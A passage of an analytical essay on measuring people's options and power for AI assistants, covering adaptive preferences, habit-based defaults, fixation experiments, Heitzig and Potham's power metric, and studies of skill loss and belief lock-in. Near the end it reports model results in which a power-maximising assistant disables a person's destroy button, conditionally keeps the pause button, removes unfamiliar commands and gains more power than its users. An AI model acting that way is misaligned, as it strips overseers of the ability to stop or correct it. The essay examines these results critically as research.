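Adaptive preferences are a problem for any measure based on what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a perfectly contented slave would be free, and people could become freer by wanting less. Many defenders of negative liberty avoid this problem by counting whatever a person *might* want. Heitzig and Potham's sum over possible goals also avoids it, so the owner's score doesn't rise if she gives up hope of opening a second shop.

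The problem returns if the measure charges for concepts a person lacks. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Suppose, extending her example, that a local office would have dug a well for any village that reported unsafe water. A woman who didn't think her water was unsafe would almost never have reported it, so the measure would treat the well as barely an option for her. The objection is that the measure records an injustice as a fact about her own limited options.

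In one way this is what a measure should do. The woman really couldn't get the well, and a score that credited her with it would make her situation look better than it was. A low score also doesn't have to mean that she deserves less. Heitzig and Potham combine the scores of different people by the formula

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},\qquad \xi>0,$$

where *I*ₕ is the power of person *h* and ξ sets how much priority goes to those with the least. Suppose four people have one bit each and ξ is 2. If one of them falls to zero, no gain to the other three can make up for it, however large. An assistant with this objective would have a strong reason to help the woman with the low score.

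This answer works for giving people new options but not for protecting options they don't yet understand. Suppose a person is sure of achieving three goals and has a 1 per cent chance of achieving a fourth, because she lacks the concept for it. With ζ = 2, removing the fourth goal lowers her score by about 0.00005 bits. If she had the concept and were sure of success, the same removal would lower it by 0.42 bits. Giving extra weight to badly off people hardly helps, because it multiplies a loss that is close to zero. The people whom deprivation has left with the fewest concepts would therefore have the least protection against losing the options that the missing concepts would have opened to them. This is a serious defect if anyone uses the score to decide what to take away.

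Sometimes nobody has the concept. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened, gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and didn't get the money. Women who met to compare similar experiences later settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls it *hermeneutical injustice* when a group of people can't make sense of an important part of their lives, or explain it to others, because they have had too little influence on the shared vocabulary.

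Using the repertoire of a reasonable person in the same position wouldn't have helped Wood, since reasonable people in 1974 lacked the term too. Using her own repertoire would at least have shown that she had no easy way to state her complaint. But no measure could have listed the missing option under a name that didn't exist, so the system's list of goals would have had the same gap as everyone else's.

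### Who decides what a person is missing

An obvious remedy is to score people by the concepts they would have under better conditions, but this runs into Isaiah Berlin's warning about *positive liberty*, the idea that freedom means being in control of one's own life. Berlin feared that once a person is divided into a higher, rational self and a lower one, somebody else could claim to know what the higher self wants and force the person to do it in the name of that person's freedom. A system that valued options for the owner "as she would be with better concepts" would make this division, though it need not take the later steps.

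On John Christman's account of positive liberty, a person's freedom depends on how she forms her desires, for example whether through manipulation or ignorance, and not on what she desires. A woman who keeps to the customs of her community is free in this sense if she knew of other reasonable ways to live, weighed them up and could have chosen them. Forcing her to live differently can never make her freer. Applied to options, this account would allow an assistant to make sure that a person has come across a concept, but not to insist that she use it.

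Some liberals would reject even that. As the encyclopedia describes their position, respect for people can mean looking at them from the outside and taking their choices at face value. A state that taxes people to pay for public enlightenment spends money that they might have preferred to spend on something else. Similarly, an assistant that keeps explaining spreadsheet commands takes up attention that the owner might have preferred to give to something else. On this view, there is a deliberate reason for leaving what is in her head out of the measure.

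A measure based on a person's present concepts can also be called paternalistic, because someone has to infer what those concepts are. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that outsiders often misread deprived people as passive or unable to think for themselves, when they are making the best bargain they can. A woman who never objects to eating last may know that it is unfair but have decided that keeping her family's support matters more. An observer who inferred her concepts from her behaviour would conclude that she lacks the concept of unfairness. The system would then assign a high cost to an option that she can describe in one sentence and has good reasons to refuse.

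Khader proposes instead to work out with the people concerned what they value and which of their circumstances they would like to change. To apply this to a measure of options, we would ask the owner which commands she knows and which results she would like to be able to get, and let her correct the record.

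## How a cost learned from past choices preserves those choices

If the shop owner's default comes from how often she has chosen each option, it creates a loop. The default determines how many bits each option takes, the bits influence what she chooses next, and those choices then change the default. This loop often corrects itself, and it locks in whatever she happened to do first only under fairly specific conditions. The worked numbers in this section are original calculations that apply the formulas of Genewein and colleagues to invented cases.

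### A better option usually wins

Suppose the owner drives to the wholesaler every week. She takes the old road nine times out of ten, but a new bypass is better by one unit of utility on every trip. Let β be 1, with costs in natural units, so that the formula for the best behaviour uses *e*. When there are only two options, that formula multiplies the odds of the better one by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(B)}{p_{\text{new}}(A)}=e^{\beta}\,\frac{p_0(B)}{p_0(A)} .$$

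Here *A* is the old road and *B* is the bypass. At the end of each season, she adopts that season's frequencies as her new default.

| Season | Share of trips by the bypass | Cost of the bypass (bits) | Cost of the old road (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 23% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Her habit slows the change but can't stop it, because each season builds on the gains of the last. So basing an option's cost on how often it was chosen does not by itself cause entrenchment, in which present habits become harder to leave.

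The change takes much longer if her default gives equal weight to every trip she has ever made. If she starts with a record of 100 trips, ten of them by the bypass, she would need about 550 more trips, or over ten years of weekly driving, before the bypass made up half the record.

If the two roads are equally good, the factor is 1 and the split stays at 90 to 10 forever. Éltető and Dayan found a similar effect in their puzzle-solving program. After training it on puzzles that required placing certain blocks in a fixed order, they gave it silhouettes that it could fill in several orders. The versions of the program that could reuse whole sequences preferred the practised order, although the other orders were equally correct. The full version also examined the fewest positions before finding a solution, so in these puzzles the habit saved effort and did no harm.

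The loop can also make the old road less likely to be chosen. After twenty seasons, its default probability would be about 1 in 54 million. If a toll on the bypass then made the old road better by one unit, the owner would need another 18 seasons to return to even odds. In practice, her record would contain no recent trips on the old road, and a frequency of zero causes a different problem.

### When the best default drops an option

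An option can also reach zero even when it is sometimes the best one. Suppose customers ask the owner about past purchases. She can answer 90 per cent of the questions by sorting her spreadsheet by date (*A*) and the other 10 per cent by sorting it by customer (*B*). The right sort is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

If she always sorts by date, she earns 0.9 per question and uses no information about which question it is. If she always picks the right sort, she earns 1 but uses about 0.47 bits per question. At β = 2, subtracting 0.16 for those bits leaves her with 0.84, so she does better by ignoring the difference between the questions.

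To find out when sorting by customer drops out altogether, start with a default that always picks *A* and move a sliver of probability, ε, to *B*. Once she behaves as well as possible for a given default, her net utility in situation *w* is (1/β) ln *Z*(*w*). For questions that call for *A*, moving the sliver lowers ln *Z* by about ε(1 − *e*^(−β)). For questions that call for *B*, it raises ln *Z* by about ε(*e*^β − 1). Weighted by how often each kind of question comes up, the change is

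$$\varepsilon\left[0.1\,(e^{\beta}-1)-0.9\,(1-e^{-\beta})\right]=\varepsilon\left[0.9\,e^{-\beta}+0.1\,e^{\beta}-1\right].$$

Moving a small amount of probability to sorting by customer doesn't help as long as 0.9*e*^(−β) + 0.1*e*^β is at most 1, which holds for β up to ln 9, or about 2.2. Moving a larger amount doesn't help either, because the objective is concave in the default. For these values of β, the best default gives sorting by customer a probability of zero, so its selection cost is infinite. At β = 3, the best default gives it a probability of 5.8 per cent, and she uses it for about 55 per cent of the questions that call for it.

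An option that is needed less often takes more resources to keep. If only 1 question in 100 required sorting by customer, that option would drop out at any β up to ln 99, or about 4.6.

However, an option that is seldom needed can stay in the best default if the stakes are high enough. At β = 2, sorting by customer stays in if it is worth more than about 1.09 when it is the right sort. If only 1 question in 100 calls for it, it has to be worth about 2.2. A tenant's claim against a landlord could stay in the owner's default if she knew how much money was at stake.

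### Zero and almost zero

Dropping an option is not a mistake as long as the situations stay the same. Suppose the shop then starts offering accounts to regular customers, and half the questions now call for sorting by customer. The same test gives ½*e*^(−β) + ½*e*^β − 1, which is positive for every β above zero, so the best default always includes both sorts. At β = 2, the best default gives each sort one half. The owner would then choose correctly 88 per cent of the time, for a net utility of 0.72 per question. If she keeps sorting by date, her net utility is 0.5.

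But updating can't take her from the old default to the new one. The formula multiplies each action's default probability by some factor, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. Someone who searches by drawing actions from her default will never draw it either. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues require the starting distribution to give some probability to every action that the solution uses.

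A very small probability can recover, unlike a probability of zero. Suppose the owner had started out equally likely to sort by date or by customer, when 90 per cent of the questions called for sorting by date. At β = 2, seasonal updating would have reduced the probability of sorting by customer to about 0.8 per cent after ten seasons and 0.15 per cent after twenty, but never to zero. Once the questions changed, it would recover to 7 per cent in three seasons and 32 per cent in five.

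The trap requires a probability of exactly zero. The formula only approaches zero, but counting past choices can easily produce one. If the probability of sorting by customer is 0.15 per cent, a season with 200 questions has about a 74 per cent chance of containing no sort by customer. If she then sets her default to that season's frequencies, she loses the option permanently.

The probability of choosing an option can also fall to zero because the person never considers it. Liu and Gershman model this by deleting the missing actions from the payoff table and finding the best policy for those that remain. Their first example has six equally common situations, each with its own best action. Someone who considers only three of the actions can choose the best one in at most half of the situations, however many bits she can use.

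These facts are about models, and the owner herself can choose options that are not in her record. An annoyed customer might remind her that she can sort by name, and she would know at once how to do it. But if an observer calculates her default from her record, the measure will give that option an infinite cost, as if she could not do it. An assistant that acts on the measure could then make the error harder to notice.

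### Missing a better solution

Experiments on problem solving show how strongly a recent habit can keep people from noticing an option they have the concepts to use. The best-known ones use imaginary water jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a problem from Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiment, in which people have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out exactly 100. They can fill the largest jug, pour off 21 units and then pour off 3 units twice.

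*Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, summarises an experiment in which participants first solved five problems that all had the same kind of solution. The next two problems could be solved either that way or by a shorter method. For example, with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units, participants could get 20 units by the long method or by pouring 3 units out of the full 23-unit jug. Over 80 per cent used the long method. On a further problem that only the short method could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of a control group who had not done the first five problems.

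Participants must have subtracted one small number from another thousands of times in their lives, yet five problems were enough to keep them from noticing that solution. If a default explains this, it must give great weight to recent choices or to choices in a similar setting, rather than simply count choices over a lifetime.

If the default is based on frequency, more practice with the long method should also make the short one harder to see. Luchins reported anecdotally that extra practice made no difference. But Crooks and McNeil, in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied the number of practice problems from none to at least 20 and found that more practice hindered people.

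Water-jug experiments give people only a few minutes of practice, so Bilalić and colleagues studied expertise using chess. They showed strong players a position with two winning sequences and gave them unlimited time to find the shortest. One was a five-move checkmate that every serious player learns early, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. Players who missed the shorter win then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

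| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (well above average) | – | 63% |
| Class B (above average) | – | 13% |
| Class C (average) | – | 0% |

When the familiar win was available, each group of experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did when it wasn't. In an actual game, a player would almost never lose to someone that much weaker. The groups were small, however. The 18 per cent of Masters, for instance, were two people. A second experiment, which used several positions and asked for the best move instead of the shortest win, found a gap of similar size.

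Twelve other experts looked at both solutions and predicted that 59 per cent of Candidate Masters would find the short win, but none did.

All the players said they had looked for a shorter solution after spotting the familiar checkmate. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked the eyes of a new group of Candidate Masters and found that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar solution, even while they believed they were searching for another. The effect persisted even when the familiar solution no longer worked. Players who had first seen the position with both wins took 78 seconds to solve the version with only the short one, while comparable players who had not seen the earlier position took 37 seconds.

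A player who searches this way resembles someone who keeps drawing from the same default. The theory attributes these repeated draws to the familiar solution's high probability, but the eye movements suggest that finding one solution actively directs attention away from the others, and a fixed default has no mechanism for that.

### People who know the answer and don't think of it

A person can also overlook an unusual use of a familiar object. In the 1940s, Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. They could empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it, but often didn't think of this. Mark Ho writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people who fail know that a box can be tacked to a wall, and that they accept the answer as soon as they hear it.

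Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, trace this kind of failure to two costs. Representing the details of a problem takes effort, so people simplify. Switching to a different simplification also takes effort, so they stick with the one they have. They tested this in two online studies with 377 and 294 adults. According to Ho's article, participants navigated mazes of notched blocks. The notches were of little use at first but offered shortcuts in later mazes. People tended to ignore the notches early on and then kept treating the blocks as solid when a notch would have saved them time. A model with both costs accounted for their good and bad routes and their reaction times.

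The cost of switching depends on how a person is representing the problem now, not on how often she has chosen a route. It is closer to the cost of loading a different model, which Genewein and colleagues expected to be small, than to the selection cost. If switching explains most of the rigidity, a measure that counts past choices measures the wrong thing. A person who had just taken one notch might find the next one easy, even after ignoring notches in hundreds of mazes.

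### Limits of the fixation effect

Stronger players were less likely to get stuck across the chess experiments, so the results do not show that expertise makes people rigid. Every Grand Master in the first experiment found the short win. Bilalić and colleagues also included an easier position, in which all the experts found the best move. In another experiment, they gave twelve specialists a position in which a standard plan looked wrong but was right. Four of the five Grand Masters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did. The strongest players have presumably met the familiar checkmate most often, but they have also met more of the alternatives, and a default depends on how often an option has come up relative to its alternatives.

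People also abandon a habit more readily when it fails. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* distinguishes forced switching, when a known solution stops working, from optional switching, when it still works but something else may be better. Even young children are good at forced switching after feedback. Optional switching is harder, partly because the time spent finding and learning a new strategy can outweigh its benefits.

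After the shop introduces accounts, the owner's usual sort fails for half the questions. This nearly forces her to switch, and she would probably notice the failures. The formula with a default of zero predicts that she would never notice, so it exaggerates how stuck she is. She is more likely to stay stuck without a command for totals, because the calculator always gives her the right answer in the end.

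### Keeping every option above zero

The simplest remedy within the theory is a floor, a minimum default probability for every option. Suppose the default probability of sorting by customer can never fall below 1 per cent. At β = 2, while 90 per cent of the questions call for sorting by date, the floor lowers the owner's net utility from 0.9 to about 0.899 per question, a loss of about 0.8 units over a thousand questions. After the questions change, her use of sorting by customer rises from 1 per cent to 3.5 per cent in the first season, 11 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. Once her default had fully adapted, she would recover the 0.8 units within about four questions.

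The floor uses so little of the available probability because she has only two options. With a thousand options, a floor of 1 per cent each would add up to ten times the available probability. A floor of 1 in 100,000 would fit, but an option at the floor would then take 16.6 bits. Somebody also has to list the options, and any option left off the list stays at zero probability. Adding an imaginary visit to each of the owner's lunch places protects them less, because that visit's share of her record shrinks as the record grows.

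A floor helps the owner's future choices more than it raises her present score. With a default of 1 per cent and β at 2, she has about a 7 per cent chance of sorting by customer when she needs to. On Heitzig and Potham's power measure with ζ = 2, a goal that depends on sorting this way would add 0.07², or about 0.005, to the sum, while a goal she is sure to reach adds 1. The option would therefore still count for almost nothing, although she could learn to use it again within a few seasons.

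Liu and Gershman's statistical correction can't replace a floor, because it has no effect on actions that the agent never draws. It gives more weight to actions that the agent is unlikely to draw, so an action drawn ten times too rarely counts ten times as much when it is drawn.

Another way to avoid an infinite cost is to treat habit as a bonus. The program in Éltető and Dayan's study scores each possible move *a* by

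$$Q(a)=\frac{w}{n}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}+h\,p(a).$$

Here *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move in its search, *w* is the number of those tries that led to a solution, and *N* is the total number of tries from the same position. *p*(*a*) is the probability of the move given the program's past sequences, and *h* sets the strength of habit. A move with no history gets no bonus but can still be chosen. With *h* at 5, as in the simulations, habit can put such a move at most 5 points behind, whereas a logarithmic cost would rule it out.

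But with a bounded bonus, the modeller can no longer interpret costs in bits. The bonus breaks Ortega and Braun's rule that costs add up over stages, so an option's total cost would depend on how the modeller divided the choice into steps.

### Trying neglected options

The middle term in the program's formula rewards exploration. It grows when the program has tried a move only a few times and other moves many times. Its effect depends on its size relative to habit. With *c* at 1 and a budget of 50 positions, the exploration bonus for a move tried once is at most about 2 points, while habit can add up to 5. Éltető and Dayan chose these values for demonstration and did not try to optimise them.

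The owner could explore by picking a sort at random for one question in 50. If she otherwise always sorted by date, her earnings would fall from 0.9 to 0.892 per question. That is about ten times the loss from the 1 per cent floor, although she would use the rarer sort in roughly 1 per cent of cases under either plan. She loses less with the floor because she can judge whether sorting by customer suits the question before she uses it, instead of picking at random.

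However, the calculation for the floor assumes that she already knows how useful each sort would be. If the program's designers improved the rarer command without telling her, she could find out by trying it, but not from a floor on her default. Exploration is therefore worth more when the value of neglected options changes in ways she can't see, and less when a bad try does more harm. Sorting a spreadsheet the wrong way wastes a few seconds, but nobody should file legal claims at random to test them, because a bad claim can do much more harm.

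### Charging by description

As with her lunches, a default based on expressibility ignores how often she chooses each option, so it removes the loop. If "sort by date" and "sort by customer" are equally short in the owner's vocabulary, each has a default probability of one half and takes one bit, regardless of what she chose last year, so the default is already right when customer accounts arrive.

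Before then, it would have been a poor default for her to act on. With 90 per cent of the questions calling for a sort by date and β at 2, she would earn a net 0.72 per question, compared with 0.9 if she always sorted by date. She would earn less because she would use information to tell the questions apart and still choose the right sort slightly less often. An observer who predicted her behaviour from this default would also expect her to sort by customer far more often than she does.

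These losses matter less if we use the description-based default only to count her options, while she keeps whatever default suits her work. But the measure would then miss the kind of difficulty that Duncker found. His participants had short descriptions for "box", "tack" and "wall", so tacking the box to the wall and standing the candle in it would count as an easy option. A frequency default would rank that option as nearly impossible, since few people have ever tacked a box to a wall, even though the participants needed only a hint to find it.

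## What an AI assistant would keep, remove or teach under such a measure

An assistant that acts on a power score can raise it by making an option available, removing a confusing one, or explaining an unfamiliar one so that the person finds it more easily. Which of these raises the score most depends on the model of the person, because the score is based on how often the modelled person would attain each goal.

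### How Heitzig and Potham model the person

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a person who sometimes acts from habit and sometimes thinks. When she is in state *s* and pursues goal *g*, her behaviour is

$$\pi(s,g)=\nu\,\pi^0(s,g)+(1-\nu)\,\text{softmax}_\beta\,Q(s,g,\cdot).$$

Here ν is the probability that she acts from habit, and π⁰ is her habitual policy, which serves as the default distribution. The last term is the Boltzmann rule applied to *Q*, the value she expects from each action. This model adds habit and value, whereas the theory of selection cost multiplies them.

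Habits can change what the assistant does. Heitzig and Potham imagine an assistant that meets a single driver on a street and can commit to one side. If the driver had no habits, both sides would score the same. Suppose instead that she drives on the right out of habit 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks the assistant's side 95 per cent of the time. (The numbers here and in the examples below are original calculations.) The two end up on the same side 96.5 per cent of the time if the assistant commits to the right, but only 66.5 per cent if it commits to the left. For the same reason, an assistant that could keep only one of two equally useful commands would keep the one the shop owner already uses.

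Some features of the model aren't meant to be realistic. In the model, the person expects the assistant to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this "not for realism" but to give the assistant a reason to make commitments. A designer could also set realism aside for habits and score the owner as if she knew every command. That would protect the commands she doesn't know, but the assistant would gain nothing by teaching them to her.

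The 2026 paper by Heitzig and Potham accepts any goal-conditioned policy, meaning any rule for how the person would act in each state for each goal. The mixture of habit and thought now appears only as an example in an appendix. This version allows for learning, because the person's behaviour depends on the state of the world, which can include what she knows. But the designer has to include her knowledge in the state and lessons among the assistant's possible actions. Otherwise the assistant will treat her repertoire as fixed.

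Habits could also affect the measure through the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the system learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those goals more weight in the sum. If the owner has never asked for totals by category, the system might infer that she doesn't want them, and that goal would count for less even if she knew the command.

### Eight commands

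Suppose a program has eight commands, each serving a different goal. Four are familiar to the owner, with a default probability of 0.24 each, and four are unfamiliar, with 0.01 each. Suppose also that she chooses by the default-weighted formula from the theory of selection cost, with β = 3. She then has an 86 per cent chance of picking the command she needs if it is familiar and a 17 per cent chance if it is unfamiliar. With ζ = 2, her power is 1.63 bits. Removing the four unfamiliar commands lowers it only to 1.60 bits, because they contributed little and the familiar ones become slightly easier to pick. If a lesson instead makes all eight equally familiar, her power rises to 2.14 bits, although her chance of picking one of the old commands when she needs it falls to 74 per cent.

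An assistant that treats her repertoire as fixed therefore loses only 0.03 bits by removing half of her commands, so a slightly tidier screen could justify removing them. If the assistant can teach, it gains half a bit by keeping those commands and explaining them to her. Removing the same four after the lesson would lose 0.54 bits.

Removing the four commands raises the score if they are unfamiliar enough, which in this example means each has a default probability below about 0.3 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, she gains about 0.001 bits when the assistant removes all four.

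Even a loss of 0.03 bits only weakly deters the assistant from removing the commands, because Heitzig and Potham want it to maximise softly. They worry that the metric misses important aspects of power, so they have the assistant choose higher-scoring actions more often without always choosing the best. The probability of each action is proportional to 2^(β_r × score), where β_r sets how strictly the assistant maximises. Suppose β_r is 5, as in their simulation, the remaining parameters are 1, and only the owner's power at the next moment counts. If the assistant can only keep or remove the four commands, it removes them 47 per cent of the time. If it can also teach them, it teaches them 75 per cent of the time and removes them 12 per cent of the time.

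Heitzig and Potham mention using the score as a constraint instead, for example by forbidding the assistant to let long-term power fall. This would rule out removing the commands if the assistant changed nothing else. But the assistant could still remove them if it made up the 0.03 bits elsewhere, which would be easy.

The example depends heavily on how habit works. The table gives the owner's power in bits under different models of habit, with the same defaults for every goal.

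| Model of the owner | Now | Unfamiliar four removed | All eight equally familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, which ignores her errors | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Default-weighted choice | 1.63 | 1.60 | 2.14 |
| Habit 20% of the time, Boltzmann rule otherwise | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Habit 90% of the time, Boltzmann rule otherwise | −1.46 | −1.36 | −1.84 |

Under Heitzig and Potham's mixture, if she acts from habit 20 per cent of the time, removing the unfamiliar commands would lower her power by 0.46 bits, so the assistant has a good reason to keep them. Making them more familiar would not increase her power, because she already finds them whenever she thinks. The assistant would do better to make her stop and think more often. If she acted from habit only 10 per cent of the time, her power would rise to 1.89 bits.

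If habit drives 90 per cent of her choices, the assistant should remove the unfamiliar commands, and teaching them to her makes her worse off. Her habits in this example ignore her goal, so spreading them over eight commands makes every result less reliable. Heitzig and Potham allow habits to vary with the goal, which would weaken this effect. Still, with the same eight commands, the assistant could have reason to remove, keep or teach the unfamiliar ones, depending on an assumption about her that few designers could check.

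### What the papers prove and what they expect

The 2026 paper proves four results about how the assistant would behave, including the limit on the length of a menu. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent, the assistant does best to ask her to confirm once before it acts. If the person is perfectly rational, an assistant that can commit to a complete plan will do so, because she can then plan around it.

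In the last result, the person has buttons that pause or destroy the assistant. For most parameter settings, the assistant disables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce the person's power. In a numerical example where the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without, it leaves the pause button on as long as the chance that she presses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. So this assistant can remove an option that the person fully understands and may have good reasons to use.

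The 2025 paper gives a similar example of a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. The assistant weighs the small gain in power from having the pill against the chance that she takes it and loses almost everything. If she has about a hundred attainable goals, the assistant provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is less than one in a million.

None of these results covers people who have habits or who learn. The modeled people choose by the Boltzmann rule, make random errors, reason perfectly or press buttons with fixed probabilities. Heitzig and Potham write that their "intuition" leads them to expect the AI to teach useful skills, moderate conflicts fairly and provide useful information.

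They also expect a less welcome effect, again without formal analysis in the 2026 paper. An assistant that does research might share all its findings but be the only one able to understand some of them, and so gain more power than the people it serves. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power grows too.

A small example in the 2025 paper shows how this could happen. The assistant opens a series of boxes of switches that each control some aspect of the world. It can read every label, but the person can read fewer than half. If each box has ten switches and she can read four, the assistant hands over those four and opens the next box. After ten boxes, she has 40 switches and the assistant has 60. Handing over the switches she can't read would take time and add nothing to her score, so the assistant keeps them even though it isn't trying to withhold them from her.

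The assistant in this example can't talk, so it can't explain the labels. Even if it could, explaining them would score higher than opening another box only if it raised her power faster. The assistant might therefore skip teaching when it can more easily find new options that she already understands.

Heitzig and Potham's simulation doesn't test teaching either. A simulated person stands behind a locked door, and the assistant has to increase her power without knowing where she wants to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. But the researchers trained the model of the person first and held it fixed while the assistant learned, so the assistant could change what she could reach but not what she knew. The 2026 paper still calls for tests with real people, and the environments in Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig's work on the same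 measure contain only simulated people.

### Assistants trained on empowerment

Researchers have also built assistants around the older measure, empowerment. Heitzig and Potham report that because empowerment is hard to calculate, Du and colleagues instead used how widely the final states vary when actions are random, in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues trained a system to represent states compactly and estimated empowerment from those representations.

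An assistant trained to maximize empowerment would have a strong incentive to keep commands its owner doesn't know. In the example with eight commands, removing four lowers her empowerment by one bit. But teaching her the unfamiliar ones doesn't raise it, because the measure already counts all eight. The assistant would therefore leave her with a program full of commands she can't use.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. Its assistant learns from existing code to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. It continues only while a language model assigns the next stretch of code a high enough probability, which limits how many bits of information the stretch can contain. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a baseline assistant 78 per cent of the time.

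This seems a sensible way to save an expert from typing what she would have typed anyway. But the default comes from a language model trained on many programmers' code, and a line the model predicts easily may be new to a beginner. The assistant would then write it for her, and she would get the result without learning the concept. The preference study couldn't detect this loss because it measured which assistant people liked, not what they could do after it was taken away.

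### Getting the result without the skill

A power score can reward this kind of help and give the assistant little reason to teach. Suppose the owner is certain to get three results, and the fourth is her totals by category. Without an assistant, a lesson that raises her chance of getting the totals from zero to 90 per cent adds about 0.34 bits to her score. If an assistant produces the totals on request and is available 99 per cent of the time, the same lesson raises her chance only from 99 to 99.9 per cent and adds about 0.006 bits.

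The more dependable the assistant, the less a person's own skill adds to the score. Heitzig and Potham's proposal that the assistant should allow for its own failure helps only if the assumed failure rate is high. If the assistant assumes it will be unavailable 20 per cent of the time, the lesson adds about 0.12 bits to the score.

People seem to learn less when an AI system does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which programmers had to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the 52 participants used Python professionally. Half could ask GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for help, while the other half had only documentation and web search.

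The participants took a quiz a few minutes after using the new concepts. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work, reports average scores of 50 per cent for the group with AI and 67 per cent for the group without it. (Its chart shows about 65 per cent for the second group, which fits the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 in the newsletter.) Those with AI took about 23 minutes on the task and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. So on average, the programmers who used AI learned less and didn't clearly save time.

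The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that participants without AI ran into three times as many errors during the task, some of them directly related to the quiz. They presumably learned from fixing these errors, and an assistant that removed every obstacle would also have removed that practice.

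Using AI didn't always lead to a low score. Participants who had the assistant write the code and then checked that they understood it averaged 86 per cent. But they were only part of a group of 26, and they had chosen how to use the assistant, so they may have been the keener learners. A second experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to assistants that explain or assistants that only produce code.

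The quiz also came too soon to show much about lasting skill. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data can't show whether AI erodes skills across a population. Records of AI use include tasks and outputs, but not whether users could later do those tasks alone. Controlled experiments measure this more directly, but only in narrow groups and settings, and the results vary greatly with the assistant's design.

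Fan proposes linking consenting people's records to separate tests of what they can do, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. A power measure also needs separate tests, because a system that scores its owner only while helping her can't tell whether she has learned a command or handed it over to the system.

### When an AI system learns from the people it influences

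An assistant that learns the owner's default from her record also affects what goes into that record. It might offer her the commands she usually chooses, then treat her choices from that list as new evidence of what she prefers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a similar loop with beliefs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, where *lock-in* means a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

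In the mathematical model, each user keeps making noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. She tells an AI system what she believes, and it sends back a summary of everyone's beliefs. She treats the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice. The AI system then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone.

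Whether this does lasting harm depends on trust. Let *N* be the number of participants, including the AI system. λ₁ is the weight that the system gives to each user's reported belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's report as much as one's own belief. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to converge on the truth, with probability 1, whenever

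$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1 .$$

New measurements add confidence at a steady rate, but above this threshold the confidence already in circulation multiplies, so errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything the group observes later. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to cross it. With one user and a private assistant, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one of them must give more weight to the other's reports than to its own. A loop with a private assistant is therefore much less dangerous in this model, unless the owner trusts the assistant's picture of her more than she trusts herself.

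Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" on topics such as population decline, without knowing that it took its views from them. On each of the four topics, their views converged towards one extreme. But the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority, and language models playing people may be persuaded more easily than people are.

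The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations with OpenAI's models on a public website, starting with about 838,000 and removing those that looked automated. They measured the variety of users' concepts, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose, on the main measure, among people using GPT-3.5-turbo.

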